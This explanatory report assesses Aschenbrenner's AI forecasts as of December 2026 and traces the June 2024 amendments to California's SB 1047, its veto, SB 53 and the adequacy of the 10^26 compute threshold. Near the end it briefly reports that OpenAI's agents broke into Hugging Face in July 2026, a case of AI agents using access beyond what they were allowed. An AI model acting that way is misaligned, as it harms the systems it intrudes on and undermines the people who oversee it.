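CAIS had to assume that China's effort depends on what the US does. Aschenbrenner's account supports this, because he expected soaring American valuations and giant data centres to alert Beijing. CAIS also had to assume that restraint would leave the world safer even if China did not reciprocate, and it proposed no way to make China do so. Its objection to acceleration does not apply to everything Aschenbrenner recommended, since he was prepared to let tighter security slow American labs by 10%.

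*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the objection further. It mainly argues that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to bring that struggle about, so Aschenbrenner could not present his forecast as neutral. This is plausible because officials and investors read his essay, though it is easy to exaggerate one writer's influence on the Chinese government.

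Rob Bensinger replied within days of publication. He worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI risk, but was giving his own opinion. He agreed with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could be close and that the labs needed much better security, but disagreed that anyone could learn to control it in time. He called for an international halt to its development. If Bensinger is right about the difficulty, it matters little which country is ahead, even by two years.

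CAIS's director proposed an alternative the following year. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that no country could safely bid for dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt, by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believed it already described relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommended clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for each side to see what the other was building.

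The programme proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues has more in common with Aschenbrenner's than the newsletter's objection would suggest. Like him, they wanted secure model weights, tight control of AI chips and more chip manufacturing in the US. They also thought voluntary pauses by companies could not stop the competition. Aschenbrenner had foreseen sabotage too, but he wanted to avoid it by getting far enough ahead, while Hendrycks and colleagues relied on the threat of sabotage to deter anyone from trying to get that far ahead. Their approach fills the gap that CAIS left in 2024, provided that governments can detect a dangerous project in time. Detection would be hard if the decisive progress took less than a year and came from better algorithms, which are much easier to hide than a data centre.

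### The forecasts in December 2026

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions, some of which have now passed.

| Subject | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem-solving | AI outperforms PhDs | 2025–26 | Correct |
| Revenue | $100 billion a year from AI at one large technology company | Mid-2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic have reached it together, but neither has alone |
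| Algorithmic efficiency | About 100 times better than for GPT-4 | End of 2027 | Ahead of forecast |
| Training compute | 100 to 1,000 times GPT-4's | End of 2027 | Far behind for most of Anthropic's models |
| Power | A training cluster using 10 gigawatts | About 2028 | Too early to judge |
| Lab security | Key secrets leak to China | June 2026 | Unknown |
| Automated research | AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Partly there |
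| Speed of research | Ten times faster | 2028 | No clear acceleration yet |
| Government | A national AGI project | 2027–28 | Controls on some releases; the labs remain separate companies |

Aschenbrenner was right about problem-solving. In 2024 the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and he expected models to beat the test within a generation or two. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has since scored 94.3%, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of the essays. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day, and the model got 49 right.

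Most other forecasters underestimated AI. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, missed by more than AI experts did. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Reports of OpenAI's revenue later turned out to be too high because of how they counted sales through partners, but the combined figure was still above $100 billion in the autumn. Aschenbrenner had predicted that a single company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion, so he was close on the size of the market but wrong about who would earn the money.

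Aschenbrenner called algorithmic progress "dramatically underrated", but his own forecast for it was too low. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice his rate. Over four years, that is a gain of about 1,300 times, compared with the 100 times he expected. Training compute has grown more slowly than he forecast, at least at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. By the estimates in Aschenbrenner's essay, this is at most about 12 times as much as GPT-4 used, and possibly less than three times. Anthropic has kept up with the frontier largely through better algorithms.

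Dubach found that the forecasts about computing and energy had held up better than the political ones. Aschenbrenner had argued that electricity would limit AI more than chips would, and that American natural gas could supply it. The industry came to agree on both points. However, he underestimated equipment delays. He thought large gas plants could be built in about two years, but waits for the biggest turbines have reached six years. Even so, SemiAnalysis' *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* projects that one company could have 10 gigawatts a year earlier than he expected, although spread over several sites.

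Aschenbrenner also thought that China might outbuild the US because it can add power plants so quickly, but so far it has not. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. China has plenty of energy, the constraint he had emphasised, but too few advanced chips.

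The prediction about leaks may never be settled, because successful spies keep their thefts secret. Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, as Aschenbrenner expected if secrets leaked, but published research and capable Chinese engineers could also explain this. The evidence that security remained inadequate is stronger. War on the Rocks (2025) published a call for military-grade protection more than a year after the essays. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the co-leader of a cross-industry task force said it hoped to make it possible for American labs to reach the highest level of protection within three years.

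The government has become more involved, though in a form that Aschenbrenner dismissed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Aschenbrenner had called licensing and similar plans a "category error" because he expected the state to run the development of superintelligence itself. His forecast runs until 2028, so it could still prove correct.

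The most important forecast concerns AI research, and the evidence on it is hard to interpret. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is rapid improvement, but staff choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of the company's research that AI does. The agents were also much better at some tasks than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that delivers models to users.

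Google DeepMind reported in the same month that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The measurements deserve more weight than his remark, although he may have had newer models in mind.

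None of this refutes Aschenbrenner, who expected partial automation to make little difference while people remained the bottleneck. But his timetable is now tight. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after his date for AGI. For his timetable to hold, research would then have to become ten times faster before the end of that year.

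## What did the Assembly amendments of June 2024 change in SB 1047?

Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to require developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May. The text then changed twice in June, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Wiener made the first changes on 5 June, mainly to reassure smaller companies. The Assembly's privacy committee made the second on 18 June, when it approved the bill 8 to 0. The committee's changes went further, and several made the bill stricter.

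### What the bill required

The 18 June version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations, so the bill was aimed at future models.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol that set out which tests it would run. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It defined critical harm as any of the following:

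- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it with criminal intent;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

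Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and certify every year that they were complying. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

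### Wiener's amendments of 5 June

The Senate's version had covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to have "similar or greater performance". Critics worried that ordinary models would soon cross the compute threshold as computing became cheaper, and that the performance clause would cover small models as training methods improved. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported that Wiener kept the 10^26 threshold, added the $100 million floor and removed the performance clause. Supporters of regulation complained that this weakened the bill and would make it outdated sooner.

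Wiener also specified who was responsible when one company fine-tuned another's model. If the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the computing power that had gone into the original, the result counted as a new model and the second company was responsible for it. Otherwise, it was a "derivative" and the original developer remained responsible.

### The committee's amendments of 18 June

| Subject | 5 June text | 18 June text |
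|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Fixed at 10^26 operations | 10^26 at first; the regulator could change it from 2027 |
| Models certified as lacking hazardous capabilities | Exempt from most duties | No exemption |
| Fine-tuning that transfers responsibility | More than 25% of the original computing power | At least 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Outside audits | Optional accreditation scheme for auditors | Compulsory from 2028 |
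| Regulator | Frontier Model Division, in the Department of Technology | The same division, in another agency and under a five-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Shutdown | All copies held by the developer or a computing cluster, with an exception for some licences | Training, the model itself and derivatives the developer controls |

The largest change was to remove the "limited duty exemption". Under the 5 June text, a developer could be exempt from most of the bill by certifying that its model had no hazardous capabilities and would not come close to having any. The committee's staff thought it made little sense to treat very large models as inherently risky and then exempt some of them completely.

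The committee gave the regulator power to revise the compute thresholds because it did not trust the existing numbers. Its staff thought that a model trained with only 10^25 operations might one day be dangerous, while one trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The regulator could not change the $100 million floor, which only the legislature could lower.

The 5 June text required developers to "refrain" from releasing a dangerous model, which arguably meant only that they had to try not to. The committee replaced this with a prohibition. It also closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

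The committee had less success deciding which harms to exclude. The earlier text excluded harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Committee staff warned that this might excuse the maker of a robot that stabbed people, because the maker could have used a knife instead. The committee instead excluded harms from information that was already publicly accessible. Its staff conceded that this was imperfect, because another AI might have put the information online.

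The new rule on fine-tuning can change which firm is responsible for a model. Suppose Firm A spends $150 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a covered model under either text. Firm B then fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25 operations. Under the 5 June text, Firm A remains responsible for the fine-tuned model, because Firm B would have to use more than 25% of the original compute, or 5 × 10^25 operations, to become responsible. Under the 18 June text, the threshold is 3 × 10^25 operations, so Firm B becomes the developer of a new covered model and takes on all the duties that come with it.

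The two thresholds are equal for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. For larger models, the committee's version passed responsibility to the fine-tuner sooner, and the gap widened as models grew. The change could also make the bill apply to companies that had spent far less than $100 million. At Firm A's prices, Firm B's fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, and the 18 June text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. The staff's assurance that the bill affected only models costing over $100 million was therefore true of the original model but not of the fine-tuning.

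### The catch-22, the kill switch and fine-tuning by others

The California Chamber of Commerce called the limited duty exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to test a model to know whether it qualified, but had to decide before training, when there was nothing to test. The problem was real, but the Chamber exaggerated when it concluded that the bill prevented companies from training frontier models. The exemption was voluntary, so a developer that could not claim it before training could still train the model under the bill's safeguards, test it, and claim the exemption afterwards.

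The committee resolved the contradiction by abolishing the exemption, which the Chamber is unlikely to have wanted. Some of the difficulty remained, because a developer still had to write a protocol before training that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a dangerous model. This was easier than certifying that a model was harmless, since the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

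Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, feared that the bill would require a kill switch, because they cannot turn off a model once someone has downloaded it. The Chamber called Wiener's June exception for some licences unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The committee's version was clearer. Developers had to be able to shut down only what they controlled, and they could build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware.

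This should have ended the argument about the switch, but it continued into August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* quoted a statement that month from the AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI, which objected to a shutdown of "all derivative models" and to the performance clause. Wiener and the committee had removed both in June. Open-source developers had a better objection, which was that the bill also held them responsible for the risks from modified copies, so they had to judge those risks before releasing a model they could never recall.

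The committee's staff doubted that anyone could do this reliably. The original developer remained responsible for its model after others fine-tuned it with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. Yet OpenAI's guidance suggested that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour. GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked figures that the staff considered roughly right.

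The committee responded by letting the regulator adjust the threshold from 2027, which would not have solved the problem. A threshold low enough to protect the original developer from harmful fine-tuning would have made many ordinary customers "developers" who had to write safety protocols. The better defence of the bill is that it required a developer to test how others might modify its model, take reasonable precautions and withhold the model if the remaining risk was unreasonable, but not to provide a guarantee. If a few hundred examples could unlock dangerous abilities in an open model, its developer might well have been unable to release it, and open-source developers were right to see that as a serious restriction.

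### Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Wiener's reply

Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the bill's most prominent opponents. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the dispute over open models affected its own products. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should regulate misuse of AI instead of the models. He said strict rules would drive innovation overseas and hinder open-source work, and that start-ups and investors felt "blindsided".

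The last complaint is weak, since the bill had been public for almost four months when it reached the Assembly, and the Senate had amended it five times. Midha's first point is stronger, because most uses of a general-purpose model are harmless and the law already punishes people who carry out attacks. But punishing attackers afterward is a poor remedy for mass casualties, and often only the developer can add safeguards beforehand.

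Wiener replied to the two companies in a letter. His main public answer to the industry was that the bill applied to "well-resourced developers" and left start-ups "free to innovate without any new burdens". The claim was fair for start-ups that built products on other companies' models, but too strong for a company in Firm B's position. Wiener called the bill a work in progress and kept changing it.

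### July, August and the veto

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July. The Appropriations Committee approved it 11 to 3 on 15 August, with amendments that drew considerably on Anthropic's criticisms. These amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, the regulator that the privacy committee had strengthened in June. The Government Operations Agency took over some of its work, and the Attorney General remained responsible for enforcement.

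The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and dropped criminal penalties for lying to the authorities. They narrowed the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred. They also exempted models whose fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, though Firm B, at $30 million, would still have been covered.

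Much of the privacy committee's work stayed in the bill, including compulsory audits from 2028 and the Board of Frontier Models. A late version of the bill, published by LegiPlex, required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by January 2027 and every year after that. It also extended the whistleblower clause to cover reports of unreasonable risk.

The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Eight of California's members of Congress had opposed the bill, which was unusual. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

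### SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, a year later. Wiener had expanded the bill in July 2025 based on recommendations from a group of experts that Newsom had convened (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The new law relies on disclosure. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

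SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but sets no standard for how a developer deals with them, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. It also doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A July 2025 draft reduced the shutdown duty to a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defended the lighter approach as a way to gather evidence about risks before lawmakers committed to rules that might soon be obsolete.

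SB 53's first important test went badly. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Wiener responded that Newsom should have accepted the original bill, and he has a reasonable case. In June 2024, SB 1047 defined a reportable incident to include a covered model acting autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The break-in fits the first part of that definition well, but OpenAI could have disputed the second part or argued that the model was not covered.

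SB 53 remained in force in late 2026, and New York and Illinois had passed comparable laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California was also returning to parts of SB 1047. In September Newsom signed laws that set up certification for independent AI auditors, but the laws do not yet require an audit of any model, and the state has until January 2029 to get the register of auditors fully working (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). In early December the Attorney General and a state senator proposed a bill with "speed limits" on AI development (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, 2026).

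### Does 10^26 still mark the frontier?

Both SB 1047 and SB 53 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to identify the most capable models. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below that threshold, and many used considerably less. Some of those models advanced the frontier, which casts serious doubt on the threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training, so the models did not fall below the threshold merely because Anthropic left that later training out. A reply to the post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 operations.

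SB 1047 would therefore have placed no duties on Anthropic for most of its 2026 models, unless a regulator had lowered the threshold. SB 53 does somewhat better because some of its duties depend on the developer rather than on each model. Anthropic has enough revenue that it must publish a framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold. But the law does not require a transparency report for a new model below the threshold, however capable it is.

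The performance clause that Wiener deleted on 5 June could have covered these models. It was flawed because it did not specify which benchmarks to use and would eventually have covered models cheap enough for a small company to train. But deleting it left the bill dependent on a compute threshold that better algorithms were making obsolete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer in December 2026 could use only about 10^24 operations to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in June 2024.

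The privacy committee saw this danger, and its power to revise the threshold would have taken effect in January 2027, just after Kaplan's disclosure. That would have helped only in part, because no regulator could have extended the bill to models below the $100 million floor without help from the legislature. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Anthropic said that its Sonnet 3.7 model was below 10^26 operations and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

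SB 53 gives officials less power still. The Department of Technology cannot change the definitions itself, but must send the legislature its first recommendations on them by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. These criteria favour a compute threshold, because a developer can calculate the operations before training starts but cannot know how capable the model will be. The state could lower the threshold, perhaps to the 10^25 operations that the EU uses, and keep the revenue test to protect small companies. That would probably cover most of the Claude models that now fall below the threshold, though the new figure would also need regular revision.
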